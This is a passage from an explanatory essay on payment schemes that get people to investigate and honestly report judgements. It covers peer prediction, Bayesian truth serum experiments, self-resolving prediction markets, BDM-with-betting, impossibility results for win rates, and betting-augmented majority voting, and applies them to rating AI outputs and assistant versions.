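Before opening a patch, for instance, Priya might predict a 90% chance that a colleague will find it sound. If she then finds a fault, she lowers her prediction to 80%, and the designer records "faulty". If she finds none, she raises it to 91%, and the designer records "sound". The designer infers her verdict from the direction of the change, so she never has to state it. This requires knowing in advance only that finding a fault makes her think others are more likely to find one, not what her predictions will be.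 The designer must collect her first prediction before she sees the patch.

The scheme is much better at rewarding honesty than work. When seven in ten colleagues will miss a fault, finding it hardly helps Priya predict what a colleague will say. Under the quadratic rule, testing the patch raises her expected pay by only about 0.1% of the stake, so the stake would need to be about £3,600 to cover the £4 that testing costs her.

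Baillon and Xu replace the probabilities with a choice between two bets. The rater bets on whether an item will get a higher or lower rating than another item drawn at random. With the payroll figures and a large group, a rater who found a fault in the patch has a 48% chance of winning if she bets on "lower" and an 8% chance if she bets on "higher". A rater who found nothing has a 12% chance with "lower" and a 17% chance with "higher". The two patches tie the rest of the time. As with the binarized scoring rule, the rater's attitude to risk doesn't matter. These bets reveal what a rater has already seen, whereas Camara and colleagues use bets to make people investigate.

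### Paying people, or telling them that honesty pays

Most people can't work out their best answer from Prelec's formula, so experimenters have usually told participants that honest answers earn the most, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that most supposed tests of the truth serum measure the effect of that statement instead. The statement is not strictly true, since honest answers earn the most only if others are honest too and the formula's assumptions hold.

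In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen hired inexpert raters online to analyse the content of a website under a range of social and financial incentives. Most incentives had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when the researchers paid them and asked them to think about their peers' answers. According to Lehmann, workers who were told that the truth serum rewarded honesty were significantly more accurate than those under a proper scoring rule. This is encouraging because the task required some effort, but it doesn't show whether the higher accuracy came from the formula, from being told that it rewarded honesty, or simply from thinking about other people's answers.

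In 2013 Weaver and Prelec ran five experiments on honesty. In several, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. When the researchers paid them using the truth serum and told them that honesty would earn the most, they claimed to recognise fewer names and were better at rejecting the invented ones. The difference remained even when participants earned a small sum for every name they claimed to know. In another experiment, people who gave up real money donated 44% of their earnings. Among those answering hypothetically, people paid using the truth serum said they would give 47%, while the others said 77%.

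One of the five experiments left out the statement about honesty and showed participants their scores after each answer. Participants claimed to know fewer invented names as they went on, which suggests that the payments can work without the statement. However, Lehmann also describes a study by Frank and others in which people reported the results of coin flips and dice rolls and were paid more for certain results. In that study, the statement reduced false reports, and showing people their scores added little.

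Recognising a name takes no investigation, so these experiments mainly show that the method can discourage exaggeration. For example, it might get Marta to admit that she doesn't understand a patch.

### Predicting people who know more

A rater has more reason to investigate if she has to predict what others will say after investigating. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and others proposed in 2021, divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median.

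The researchers tested a variant of this on 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom made ten forecasts. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and some earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records. Those who predicted the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those on a flat fee, and only slightly less accurate than those paid for accuracy. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

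Lehmann points out that the superforecasters' pay depended on the actual outcomes. Participants probably took the superforecasters' forecasts as a good guide to the truth, which they might not do with forecasts from their peers. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies affected deaths. The teams' medians were similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

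A developer could copy the first study by paying raters to predict an expert panel's verdict on each patch. Priya would then have a reason to check the patch the way she expects the experts to, whether that means testing half-penny amounts or just reading the code for three minutes.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid the need for a separate panel. Raters report in turn, and each one sees the earlier reports before stating a probability. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The designer then pays each rater, except the last few, according to how much she moved the forecast towards the final one:

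pay = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the forecast she found, q is her own and r is the final one. Suppose that the market puts the chance that patch A is sound at 80%. Priya runs it, sees the missing penny and reports 5%. If the final forecast is 2%, she earns 1.47 points. If later raters ignore her and the final forecast is 80%, she loses 1.91.

Because later raters see each report, a rater could try to profit by swaying them. The designer therefore scores a rater only if enough people report after her for their own evidence to outweigh hers, and pays the last few raters a flat fee. For an average of 20 scored raters and five on the flat fee, the market should close with a probability of 4% after each report.

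Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided that raters start from the same beliefs and each has some independent evidence. If everyone repeats the current forecast, they earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested the market on people, and they leave open what happens when evidence is costly. That matters for payroll patches, because a rater who sees a forecast of 5% may save £4 by copying it. If everyone after Priya copies her forecast, it becomes the final one, and she would have earned more by reporting 1%. The designer can prevent this by placing enough trusted raters at the end of the queue, but would then have to pay for several careful judgements of every patch.

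## Betting on other people's valuations before stating one's own

Raters who judge whether patch A pays everyone correctly are all looking for the same answer, but the value of a new AI product differs from person to person. A writing assistant might save a translator hours every week and be useless to an accountant, and neither can tell until she has tried it on her own work. The developer could wait to see how many people buy the product and pay survey participants based on that, but few would wait years for their money.

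Camara and colleagues designed a payment scheme for this case. People bet on the average value that the other participants will state, and then state their own. The scheme is called BDM-with-betting after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who proposed its method of sale in 1964.

### What people can learn, and what the designer doesn't know

In the model, each person either gets the product or goes without it. Its value to her can be negative, for instance if it would replace something she likes better. That value may depend on her own needs and on a hidden state that also affects other people, such as the product's general quality.

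The respondent chooses what to learn before she answers, and each kind of information takes an amount of effort that can differ from person to person. At least one option reveals her own value with finite effort. Camara and colleagues give the example of a consumer who spends a week testing GPT-5, though they accept that real consumers never learn their values exactly. The respondent may prefer information that takes less effort, such as a review that describes the product's general quality but not how well it suits her. In the model, she can also combine sources, an assumption that would fail if, say, she had time to prepare only one test.

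The designer wants to know the average value of the product to an informed population. He doesn't know what people can learn, what learning costs them or how their values are distributed. He can recruit as many people and spend as much as he likes, which is a generous assumption. The participants know the costs and how values are distributed, but they generally start out unsure of the hidden state and their own values.

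### Selling at a random price

Suppose a developer wants to know what a month's use of the new version of its AI assistant is worth to people who have the old one. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, each person states a value, and the developer then draws a price at random. If the value is at least as high as the price, the person gets the new version and pays that price. Otherwise, the person keeps the old version and pays nothing.

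The value Priya states determines whether she buys, but not how much she pays. Suppose she expects the new version to be worth £1 to her. If she states £1.50 and the price is £1.20, she pays £1.20 for something worth £1. If she states 50p and the price is 80p, she misses a gain of 20p. If she states £1, she buys at every price that leaves her better off and at no other.

If prices are uniform from −£2 to £2, where a negative price means that the developer pays her to switch, a person who expects a value of v but states w loses on average

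(w − v)² / 8

This formula doesn't depend on what other people say, so she does best by being honest whether or not they are. The penalty for a small lie is tiny, though. Overstating by 50p costs her about 3p.

*Explaining the BDM* reports that experimenters often find the procedure confusing to explain, and so don't trust it. It recommends presenting BDM as a list of yes-or-no choices. Priya would see a row for each price and say whether she would switch at it. The developer would then pick one row at random and carry out her choice. Even if she isn't indifferent to risk, she does best to answer every row honestly, as long as she never chooses a gamble when another is clearly better.

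BDM gets people to state what they currently expect the product to be worth. It also gives them a reason, usually a weak one, to find out more, because better-informed buyers make fewer bad purchases. With the prices above, learning her exact value is worth one-eighth of that value's variance to a buyer. Camara and colleagues cite work by Mamadehussene and Sguera suggesting that BDM may not be effective when people have no further incentive to inform themselves.

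### Adding the bet

BDM-with-betting asks each person for a forecast of the average value that the others will state, and then for her own value. The developer pays her

λ × S(forecast, others' average) − price paid, if she buys

S is a proper scoring rule, so she expects to earn most by giving her honest forecast. The stakes parameter, λ, sets how much money depends on the forecast's accuracy. The average she bets on excludes her own stated value, so she can't win the bet by changing the value she states.

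The developer estimates the population's average value by averaging the stated values. It ignores the forecasts, whose purpose was to give people a reason to learn.

In the full version, the forecast is a probability distribution. Camara and colleagues mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, which treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the average will fall below each possible threshold. The score applies the quadratic rule to the probability that the forecast implies for each threshold and adds up the results. The example that follows needs only a simpler bet, in which each person forecasts a single figure and earns λ pounds, minus λ times the squared error of her forecast in pounds.

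### An example with a £20 cost of learning

Suppose the new version is equally likely to be a general improvement, which adds £1 to everyone's value, or a general step backwards, which subtracts £1. It also suits the work of half the users, which adds £1 to their value, and doesn't suit the work of the other half, which subtracts £1 from theirs. Priya's value is therefore £2, £0 or −£2. She would have to spend £20 worth of her time testing the new version to find out which.

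Under BDM alone, she wouldn't test. If she states £0 without testing, she gains an average of 50p from the sale. Testing would raise that by 25p, to 75p, but would cost her £20. Everyone therefore truthfully states £0, and the developer learns nothing.

Now add the bet, and suppose that all the other users test. In a large group their personal differences cancel, so their average will be close to £1 if the version is an improvement and −£1 if it is a step backwards. Without testing, Priya does best to forecast £0, and her squared error is 1. If she tests, then half the time she gets a value of £2 or −£2, which tells her the hidden state and lets her forecast the average correctly. The other half of the time she gets £0, which could have come from either state, and her squared error is still 1. Testing therefore halves her expected squared error, and she gains by it if

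λ/2 + 0.25 > 20

which means that the stakes must exceed £39.50. Under the continuous ranked probability score testing also halves the expected loss, but from 0.5 to 0.25, so the stakes must exceed £79.

With stakes of £40, it is an equilibrium for everyone to test. In that equilibrium, each person states her true value, and the average of 1,000 stated values will usually be within a few pence of the correct one, £1 or −£1.

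If nobody else tests, they will all state £0. Priya can forecast that perfectly without testing, so the bet gives her no reason to test. Her only remaining reason is the 25p from the sale, and she won't spend £20 to get it. This is the uninformed equilibrium, and raising the stakes doesn't remove it. The developer's estimate is then £0, which is wrong by £1 in either state but no worse than the guess the developer could have made without asking anyone.

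The developer also pays users twice as much in the uninformed equilibrium, even though it learns nothing from their answers. When everyone tests, a user earns £20 from the bet on average, because half the time she can't tell which state she is in. When nobody tests, she earns the full £40 by forecasting £0.

What happens between these extremes depends on the stakes. If a share m of the others test, their average is m pounds in one state and −m pounds in the other, and testing improves Priya's bet by λm²/2. It is therefore worthwhile once enough other people do it:

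| Stakes | Share of others who must test before it pays her to test | How much better off each person is if nobody tests than if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | 99% | £39.75 |
| £100 | 63% | £69.75 |
| £1,000 | 20% | £519.75 |
| £10,000 | 6% | £5,019.75 |

Higher stakes make the informed equilibrium easier to reach, since a small group of testers is then enough to make testing worthwhile for everyone else. But higher stakes also increase what people would gain by agreeing not to test. A developer using the scheme should therefore keep participants from talking to one another and avoid repeated rounds that let them settle on a shared answer, as many groups did in Gao, Mao and colleagues' Halloween game.

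### When a little free information helps

The developer can break the uninformed equilibrium if some participants already know their values. If a tenth of them do, the average answer depends on the hidden state even when nobody else tests, and stakes of about £3,950 make testing worthwhile for the rest, whatever they expect each other to do. But the participants who already know must care about the same things as the rest. If they are heavy users to whom the new version is worth the same in either state, their answers don't depend on the state, so forecasting them gives the others no reason to test.

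Weak hints can also be enough to get people to learn their values. In a case Camara and colleagues work through, everyone starts with a noisy impression of the product's quality, and the only equilibrium that lasts as the group and the stakes grow is one where everyone learns her value. Suppose, in the example above, that each user's first few minutes with the new version give her a hint about the hidden state that is right two times in three. A user with a favourable hint expects a value of 33p, and one with an unfavourable hint expects −33p. Even if nobody tests, the average stated value will be 11p if the new version is an improvement and −11p if it is a step backwards. The difference is small, but at stakes above about £3,600 it is worth paying £20 to predict the average better.

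Betting on other people's valuations works because different people get different hints. If everyone gets the same hint, such as a neat layout or a glowing review they have all read, each person can predict exactly what the average valuation will be if the others don't test the output. Raising the stakes then can't rule out the uninformed equilibrium, in which nobody tests. The easily observed signals that make AI outputs hard to judge are often shared in this way.

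### Why it is enough to learn about other people

The bet rewards Priya for predicting what others will say rather than for knowing her own value, and she may find a cheaper way to make that prediction than her own £20 test. Suppose she can pay £10 for an independent review that reveals whether the new version is a general improvement. The review would let her predict the others' average perfectly, while her own test leaves her in doubt half the time, so she and everybody else will buy the review.

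Each person then states £1 if the version is an improvement and −£1 if it isn't. None of them has tested it on her own work, so each is wrong about her own value by £1. Half of the stated values are too high and half are too low, so their average is exactly right.

More generally, call the difference between a person's true value and the value she states her error. Camara and colleagues' argument has four steps:

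1. Suppose that, after everything she has learned, a person's error is still correlated with the average value the others state.
2. She could learn her own value as well, at some finite extra cost. That would reveal her error, and knowing her error would improve her forecast.
3. If the stakes are high enough, the better forecast is worth more than the extra cost. She would therefore have gone on learning, so in equilibrium her error can have almost no correlation with the others' stated average.
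4. If her error is also uncorrelated with the population's true average, it is uncorrelated with the gap between the true and stated averages. That gap is the average error. Her error is then unrelated to other people's errors, and in a large group unrelated errors cancel.

For the squared-error bet, a short calculation shows how high the stakes need to be. Learning an error with variance V, whose covariance with the others' average is C, reduces the expected squared error of her forecast by at least C²/V. If she chose not to pay c to learn it, then λC²/V cannot exceed c, so

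|C| ≤ √(cV/λ)

Quadrupling the stakes halves the largest covariance that can survive.

The first three steps hold in every equilibrium, but the fourth needs a condition that fails in the uninformed equilibrium. When everyone states £0, the stated average never changes, so nobody's error can be correlated with it. Their errors are still correlated with the true average, because everyone has missed the same hidden state. Camara and colleagues prove that, with enough people and high enough stakes, at least one equilibrium exists where the condition holds and the errors cancel.

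### When nobody needs to investigate

The average stated value can be right even if nobody tests the new version. Suppose it is worth £1 to the half of users whose work it suits and −£1 to the rest. The stated values average about £0 if everyone tests it, and £0 if nobody does, because untested users all state £0. Users can predict other people's average without testing, so the bet doesn't make anyone spend £20 on a test, but in this case the developer loses nothing as a result.

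The scheme recovers the average valuation and little else. Half of these users would pay 50p for the new version if they had tested it, but none of those who state £0 would. Camara and colleagues prove that other payment schemes have the same limit.

Shared mistakes can also arise when users' values are unrelated. Suppose values are spread evenly from −£2 to £2, and everyone knows the true average is £0. All users see the same free demonstration, but nobody knows whether it is flattering or unflattering. A flattering demonstration impresses everyone except the quarter who would benefit least, while an unflattering one impresses only the quarter who would benefit most. A user who is impressed expects a value of 75p, and one who isn't expects −75p. Under BDM alone, the average is therefore about 38p after a flattering demonstration and −38p after an unflattering one. The developer would have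 got a better estimate by not running the survey and assuming £0.

In this example, which follows the logic of one by Camara and colleagues, the bet corrects most of the mistake. If nobody tests, the average depends on which demonstration people saw, and a user who tests can make a better guess about that. For example, if she was impressed but finds the product is worth nothing to her, she knows the demonstration was flattering. But if everybody tests, the average is always £0, so she can predict it without testing. In equilibrium, some people test and others don't. If testing costs £20 and the stakes are £10,000, about 24% remain uninformed and the average is off by 9p. If the stakes are below about £570, nobody tests. The stakes have to be much higher than in the first example because the shared mistake is smaller and a user's own value is weaker evidence of it.

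All these results assume that people correctly understand how values are distributed. If every user were certain that the new version was a general improvement when it was actually a step backwards, they would all state £1, forecast £1 and win their bets. Nobody would think it worth £20 to check, because people have a reason to investigate only when they recognise that they are uncertain.

### How it differs from peer prediction

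In BDM-with-betting, as in peer-prediction schemes, a person's pay depends on what others report. Peer prediction uses one payment to get a rater both to do the work and to tell the truth, and honesty is usually her best policy only if the others are honest. In BDM-with-betting, the bet only gives people a reason to learn, and the sale gives them a reason to be honest. If Priya's colleagues all lied about their values, she would change her forecast, but she would still do best to state her own value truthfully.

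The payment formula also uses no knowledge of the participants, unlike the one in Miller and colleagues' original peer-prediction scheme. Crémer and McLean's older work in economics infers what people are willing to pay from the bets they accept, but it has to tune those bets closely to the distribution of values. BDM-with-betting needs only a standard scoring rule, a range of prices wide enough to cover everybody's value, and the stakes.

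The stakes are the one figure that a developer could easily get wrong. Camara and colleagues' guarantee concerns a sequence of surveys in which both the number of people and the stakes grow without limit, but a developer running one survey has to choose a fixed amount. In the first example, £39 is too little and £40 is enough, but the developer couldn't work that out without knowing the £20 cost of testing. It could time a few people trying the product, then set the stakes generously. But generous stakes also raise the reward for staying ignorant together, as the table shows.

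BDM requires something that the participant can use and doesn't already have. A rater in a data-labelling firm has no payroll to run, so BDM would elicit a value of zero for patch A. A developer also can't sell a user a legal memo that she has already read in order to judge it. The scheme fits better when the participants are real users and the product is continuing access to a model, such as a month of the new version in place of the old one. It would measure, in pounds, how much better users think one model is than another after they have had a reason to test both. This could help a developer decide which model to release, but it would not replace the thousands of separate comparisons that train a reward model.

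The bet also wouldn't help Marta if she could never work out what a coding assistant was worth to her. The argument that errors cancel holds only if she can learn this and the stakes are high enough to make learning it worthwhile.

Camara and colleagues offer only theoretical results, with no evidence that the scheme works in practice. They note that the kind of equilibrium they rely on often leads to unrealistic conclusions. The study appeared at the 2025 EC conference on economics and computation, and Camara's website still listed it as a working paper in April 2026.

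Baillon and colleagues' peer-betting experiment suggests that betting on other people's answers can motivate effort, but the confusion that Danz and colleagues found under a single scoring rule could be worse in BDM-with-betting. Participants have to understand both a scoring rule and a random-price sale, and predict what strangers will say after deciding whether to investigate. Someone who misreads the bet may see no reason to spend £20 on testing, and at stakes of £40, a few such people are enough to make testing a bad investment for everyone else.

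## What no payment scheme can recover

BDM-with-betting can recover the average value that informed people would place on a product. But it has an uninformed equilibrium, and it reveals little about how values vary around the average. Camara and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can do better in general, even with unlimited money and participants.

### Two standards and a benchmark

Their results concern statistics of informed values, which the designer could calculate if each person knew what the product was worth to them. Each statistic is the population average of some function σ of a person's informed value, v. For the average value, σ(v) = v. For the share of people who would gain from the product, σ(v) is 1 when v is positive and 0 otherwise.

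The designer wants a scheme that works in every setting the model allows. The stronger standard requires the designer's estimate to be right in every equilibrium once enough people take part. The weaker standard requires it to be right in at least one equilibrium and at least as good as a no-information benchmark in all the others.

The benchmark is the best estimate by someone who knows how likely each hidden state is and how values are distributed in each, but not which state is true. If a new version of an AI assistant is equally likely to raise or lower everyone's value by £1, as in the earlier example, that estimate is £0. Camara's team regards the benchmark as a low bar, but the designer can still fall short of it because he doesn't start out knowing those probabilities and distributions.

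Only a constant meets the stronger standard, and the designer can know a constant without asking anyone what they value. Only the average and linear rescalings of it, such as the average in pence, meet the weaker standard.

### Why a bad equilibrium always remains

In that example, the new version also suits only half of users, so it is worth £2, £0 or −£2 to Priya, and finding out which costs her £20. Under any payment scheme, if nobody else tests, the others' answers can't depend on whether the version is a general improvement, so testing won't help her predict or match them. It can only help her decide whether to take the new version. At best, she would take it only in the quarter of cases where it is worth £2 to her, an average gain of 50p, so neither she nor anyone else will spend £20 on testing.

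The scheme therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody tests and the designer receives the same answers whether the version is better or worse. Early hints or a few informed users can rule out this equilibrium in some settings, but the designer can't be sure his is one of them.

The average still meets the weaker standard, because high-stakes betting leaves people's errors almost uncorrelated with the average they state. Write T for the true average and A for the stated one. If the gap between them is uncorrelated with A, then

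average squared error = Var(T − A) = Var(T) − Var(A)

The no-information estimate has an average squared error of Var(T), so the stated average is never worse. In the uninformed equilibrium, A never changes, and the two errors are equal.

### Two populations with the same answers

Other statistics fail even this weaker standard. Suppose that in population one, half of users would gain £1 from the new version and half would lose £1. Everybody knows this overall split. A free trial has already shown 60% of users, half from each group, which group they are in. The other 40% expect a value of £0 and would have to spend £20 to find out which group they are in.

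No scheme can get that 40% to test. A user's tastes don't help predict another user's answers, so a bet gives her no reason to learn her own tastes. Learning how much she values the version would let her take it only if it suits her, which is worth at most 50p. Camara and colleagues' general proof uses a rougher bound that would require a testing cost above £10 here.

In population two, 30% of users would gain £1 from the version, 30% would lose £1, and the remaining 40% would gain exactly £0. All users know how much the version is worth to them.

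Under BDM, 30% of each population state £1, 40% state £0 and 30% state −£1. No other payment scheme can separate the two populations either, because someone who expects £0 and someone who knows that her value is £0 earn the same on average from any given answer. An answer that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so for every equilibrium in population one, population two has an equilibrium with the same answers in the same proportions.

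| Statistic of informed values | Population one | Population two |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | £0 | £0 |
| Share who would gain | 50% | 30% |
| Average size of the gain or loss | £1 | 60p |
| Average gain if each user could choose her version | 50p | 30p |

Nobody is uncertain about the distribution in either population, so the no-information benchmark equals the true share who would gain, which is 50% in one population and 30% in the other. The designer has to give the same estimate for both, so he misses the benchmark in at least one. If he says 40%, he is wrong by ten points in both.

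The same construction works for other statistics. It replaces people who are equally likely to have value a or b with people whose value is halfway between. A statistic survives every such swap only if

[σ(a) + σ(b)] / 2 = σ((a + b) / 2)

for every a and b. Apart from some very irregular functions that the theorem excludes, only straight lines satisfy this. The share of people who would buy at a given price fails it, so a firm can't count on learning future demand this way.

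The designer couldn't reliably learn the 50% figure by asking users in population one, who know it, and penalising them if their answers disagree. Telling the truth would be an equilibrium, but so would everyone saying 30%, and the designer couldn't tell which equilibrium he was seeing. Real users of a new product also seldom know what share of other people would benefit from it.

### What this means for win rates

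Camara and colleagues write about demand for products, but their result also applies to AI preference data. Let v be how much more output A is worth to a person than output B, once she understands both. The share of people who would prefer A if informed is the share with a positive v. This share is the statistic that differs between the two populations, so no payment scheme can guarantee even the weaker standard for it. But BDM-with-betting can recover the average strength of preference, which is the average of v, in a good equilibrium.

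The output that most users prefer can differ from the one that is worth more on average. If 70% of users prefer A by 10p and 30% prefer B by £1, A wins 70% of comparisons, but B is worth 23p more on average. A developer that wants to please as many users as possible needs the win rate, while one that wants to maximise total benefit needs the average difference in value.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether comparisons from users with different values contain enough information to secure a high average benefit. It measures the loss as distortion, which is the average benefit under the best possible policy divided by the average benefit under the trained one. This loss can arise even when every user is informed, because a choice between A and B doesn't record how strongly the user prefers one to the other.

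That work assumes that users choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so someone who slightly prefers A sometimes picks B. This makes the informed win rate a smoother statistic, and the size of the error depends on how much tastes differ. Suppose that A is four points better than B for half of users and equally good for the rest, and that 40% of users can't tell which group they are in. If all users were informed, they would choose A 74% of the time. If A were instead exactly two points better for that 40%, the figure would be 80%, but the designer might get the same answers in both cases. With a one-point gap in place of four, the theorem would still apply, but the two figures would differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to matter.

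As an exception, the average determines what share of people would gain when values can take only two known levels. If everyone would either gain £1 or lose £1, an average of 20p means that 60% would gain, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Population two can't arise, because nobody has a value of £0. The designer must know both levels, because an average of 60p means that 80% would gain if the levels are £1 and −£1, but only 40% if they are £3 and −£1. Offering raters two buttons doesn't create this exception, because their values can still differ in strength.

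### How well the assumptions fit AI ratings

Raters at a labelling firm have no use for either payroll patch, so there is nothing to sell them through BDM. Without a sale, even the 50p incentive disappears, because what a rater receives no longer depends on whether she knows how much she values a patch. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that training on cardinal feedback, which records how strongly people prefer an output, produced models that people preferred. It suggests studying two ways to collect such feedback: willingness to pay with a fixed budget, and ratings inferred from choices between lotteries.

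The points in the budget would have to be worth something to the rater elsewhere. Otherwise, a rater who wants more influence can claim the strongest possible preference every time. Averaging raters' preferences also requires a common unit, because one NVIDIA rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Money provides a unit, but it gives more weight to users who can afford to bid more.

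The positive result for the average assumes that each person can learn her own value at finite cost. That assumption fits Priya better than Marta. It also fails if an expert knows of a security flaw that no ordinary user would find, and the result then no longer applies.

Making understanding cheaper helps, but it doesn't make the win rate fully reliable. Suppose that testing costs 10p, and that users in population one gain or lose 15p instead of £1. Learning her value is now worth at most 7.5p to a user, so the uninformed 40% still won't test, and the share who would gain is still unclear. But nobody's mistake costs her more than 15p. A developer that cares about benefit could accept that, but one that publishes win rates would still have a misleading figure.

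The size of the stakes is a harder constraint in practice. Even in the good equilibrium, if learning costs £20 and individual errors are typically about £1, the covariance bound for a squared-error bet with stakes of £2,000 a person guarantees only that the typical error in the average is at most 32p. Guaranteeing 10p requires stakes of £200,000 a person. These are worst-case figures, and £40 was enough in the earlier example. Camara and colleagues leave open which further assumptions would make limited payments sufficient.

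The theory also needs a large group of raters for each item, whereas NVIDIA collected three to five ratings per item. If informed values are equally likely to be £1 or −£1, the average of five is typically off by about 45p. Getting within 10p would require about 100 people per item, or four million ratings for a set the size of NVIDIA's. A survey comparing two whole models is much more practical, because 1,000 users can all answer the same question. A developer could instead pool ratings across many items, but this wouldn't cancel out a bias that raters share, such as a liking for tidy code.

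Participants must also start with the same beliefs and work out how others will behave, and real raters may do neither. This makes BDM-with-betting less promising, but it also makes the negative results less decisive. The theorems describe what self-interested people could do in some equilibrium, whereas a conscientious rater may run the patch because the instructions tell her to.

Finally, much depends on whether the developer wants to know a fact about the output or a rater's preference. A trusted engineer can check whether patch A pays everyone correctly, but not how much Priya values short code. Many ratings mix the two, and it helps to separate them. If an engineer first establishes that patch A loses a penny on £2.675, a rater can quickly decide how much that matters to her. The developer then pays once to find the error, rather than paying every rater to find it.

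### Ways round the limits

Camara and colleagues show that the negative result for statistics other than the average still holds under some natural restrictions on the setting. It holds even if a representative part of the population learns its values for free. Population one already contains such a group, but the designer can't tell a user who knows her value is £0 from one who is guessing. The result also holds if values are slightly correlated across people. Everyone could then learn the hidden state from a free review, and betting on other people's answers would again give them no reason to learn their own tastes.

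If the designer knows which raters are informed, they can run BDM with those raters alone and recover the whole distribution, including the win rate. This follows directly from how BDM works and needs no bet. But the informed raters must resemble everybody else, and early adopters who have spent weeks with a model may like it more than most users would.

A designer could also settle for a range. If he knows that every value lies between −£1 and £1, anyone who states either extreme under BDM must be certain of it. In the two-population example, at least 30% would therefore gain and at least 30% would lose, so the share who would gain lies between 30% and 70%. This range holds in every equilibrium, but it is wide and would be wider if fewer people were certain. Camara's team suggests looking for schemes that come close to the benchmarks in more restricted settings, but has not proved how close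 they can come.

Occasional verification provably works for questions of fact under suitable conditions, as with Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's spot checks. The developer can't verify answers about taste, but it may be able to verify the work raters do to inform themselves. The theorems assume that the developer never sees this work. If it can watch raters test the product, it can pay them directly for the testing.

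For example, a developer could invite 200 randomly chosen users to a supervised session, pay them £20 each, and then run an ordinary BDM sale. If the users learn their values during the session, the developer could typically estimate the informed win rate to within about four percentage points for £4,000 plus the cost of running the session. The method fails if users click through the session without concentrating, or if those who accept the invitation have different tastes from those who decline.

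## Group verdicts from people who each understand only part

Sometimes a developer needs one decision rather than a valuation from each person. For example, it must accept or reject patch A, and the decision will affect everyone on the payroll. BDM doesn't work here because it rewards honesty by selling the product to some people and not to others. The obvious alternative is a majority vote.

### Why voters have little reason to investigate

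Suppose a developer is considering replacing its AI assistant with a new version for all users. If the new version is better overall, 80% of users will gain £1 from it and 20% will lose £1. If it is worse overall, 40% will gain £1 and 60% will lose £1. Both cases are equally likely. A user can take a test to find out whether she would gain or lose, but it would take £20 worth of her time. The developer asks 101 randomly chosen users to vote.

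Priya's vote changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly. Even if they have all tested the new version, they split evenly only about 1% of the time when it is worse than the old one, and almost never when it is better. Testing is therefore worth about a fifth of a penny to her. A better-informed vote would also benefit other users, but she earns nothing for that.

She may even have a reason to vote against her own opinion. Without testing, she expects to gain 20p from the new version, so her honest vote is yes. But if the other 100 have tested it and split evenly, the new version is almost certainly worse, and she should expect to lose 20p. Her vote changes the result only if they split evenly, so she does better to vote no. Camara and colleagues consider this the most daunting problem with majority voting, because BDM can't be used to keep voters honest when everyone has to get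 the same outcome.

### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that a poorly informed voter can do better by abstaining, even when voting takes no effort. For example, suppose two people vote on whether to accept a software patch, and a coin toss settles ties. One is an engineer who has run the patch and will vote correctly. The other, Priya, hasn't run it and is 80% sure it is sound. If she votes to accept and the patch is sound, the engineer agrees and her vote makes no difference. If the patch is faulty, her vote creates a tie, which gives the patch a 50% chance of being accepted. The pair is therefore right 90% of the time if she votes to accept and 100% of the time if she abstains.

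Joan, who likes short code, now joins them and votes to accept patch A whatever its faults. The three of them are right 80% of the time if Priya votes to accept, 90% if she abstains and 100% if she votes to reject. Priya's vote to reject cancels out Joan's and leaves the decision to the engineer. A developer who treated her vote as an opinion would wrongly conclude that she thinks the patch is faulty.

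Experiments in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) tested this theory. Participants voted on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, after drawing a ball that either revealed the answer or gave no information. Uninformed participants adjusted their votes in the direction the theory predicts, though not fully, and the overall results closely matched its predictions. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* reports similar behaviour in larger groups. But when one side had many more committed supporters than the other, decision quality fell by more than the theory predicts.

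### Betting on the vote share

Camara and colleagues' remedy is majority-rule-with-betting. Each voter first forecasts the share of other voters who will vote yes, then casts her own vote. The developer pays her

λ × S(forecast, others' yes share)

where S is a proper scoring rule and λ sets the stakes. With a high probability, 1 − δ, the majority decides. With a small probability, δ, the developer picks one voter at random and follows her vote. This gives every voter a reason to vote for what she prefers, even if she is sure that the others won't tie. Nobody can buy votes, and a good forecaster's vote counts no more than anyone else's.

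In the example of the 101 users, suppose the bet pays λ pounds minus λ times the squared error in forecasting the yes share, written as a fraction. If all the others test, their yes share will be close to 0.8 or 0.4. Without testing, Priya forecasts 0.6 and her squared error is about 0.04. Testing lowers it to about 0.033 on average, because whether she would gain from the new version is weak evidence about whether the others would. The £20 test is therefore worthwhile for her if λ is about 3,000. If everyone tests, the developer will nearly always make the right choice, which is worth about 30p per user on average, compared with 20p for adopting the new version without asking anyone.

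There is also an equilibrium in which nobody tests. Everyone votes yes and correctly forecasts that everyone else will too. The developer adopts the new version, as it would have done without a vote.

The bet also restores honest voting. As in BDM-with-betting, high enough stakes lead each voter to learn her own value whenever that would improve her forecast. Once she knows it, her best strategy is to vote for what she prefers. If she hasn't learned her value, it can't be correlated with the yes share, so an even split among the others gives her no information about it and no reason to vote against her own opinion.

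Camara and colleagues prove that, as the number of voters and the stakes grow, at least one equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the best decision for the population. In the limit, no equilibrium does worse than choosing the option that looked better at the start, which ordinary voting doesn't guarantee.

The result for majority-rule-with-betting assumes that everyone gains or loses the same amount, and that a voter learns either her exact value or nothing. If stakes differ, a majority that barely cares could outvote a minority that cares a great deal, and if voters can learn their values partially, people who lean slightly one way could outvote people who are certain. Camara and colleagues' more general mechanism needs neither assumption, but it involves a form of vote buying, which they acknowledge would be unacceptable in many settings.

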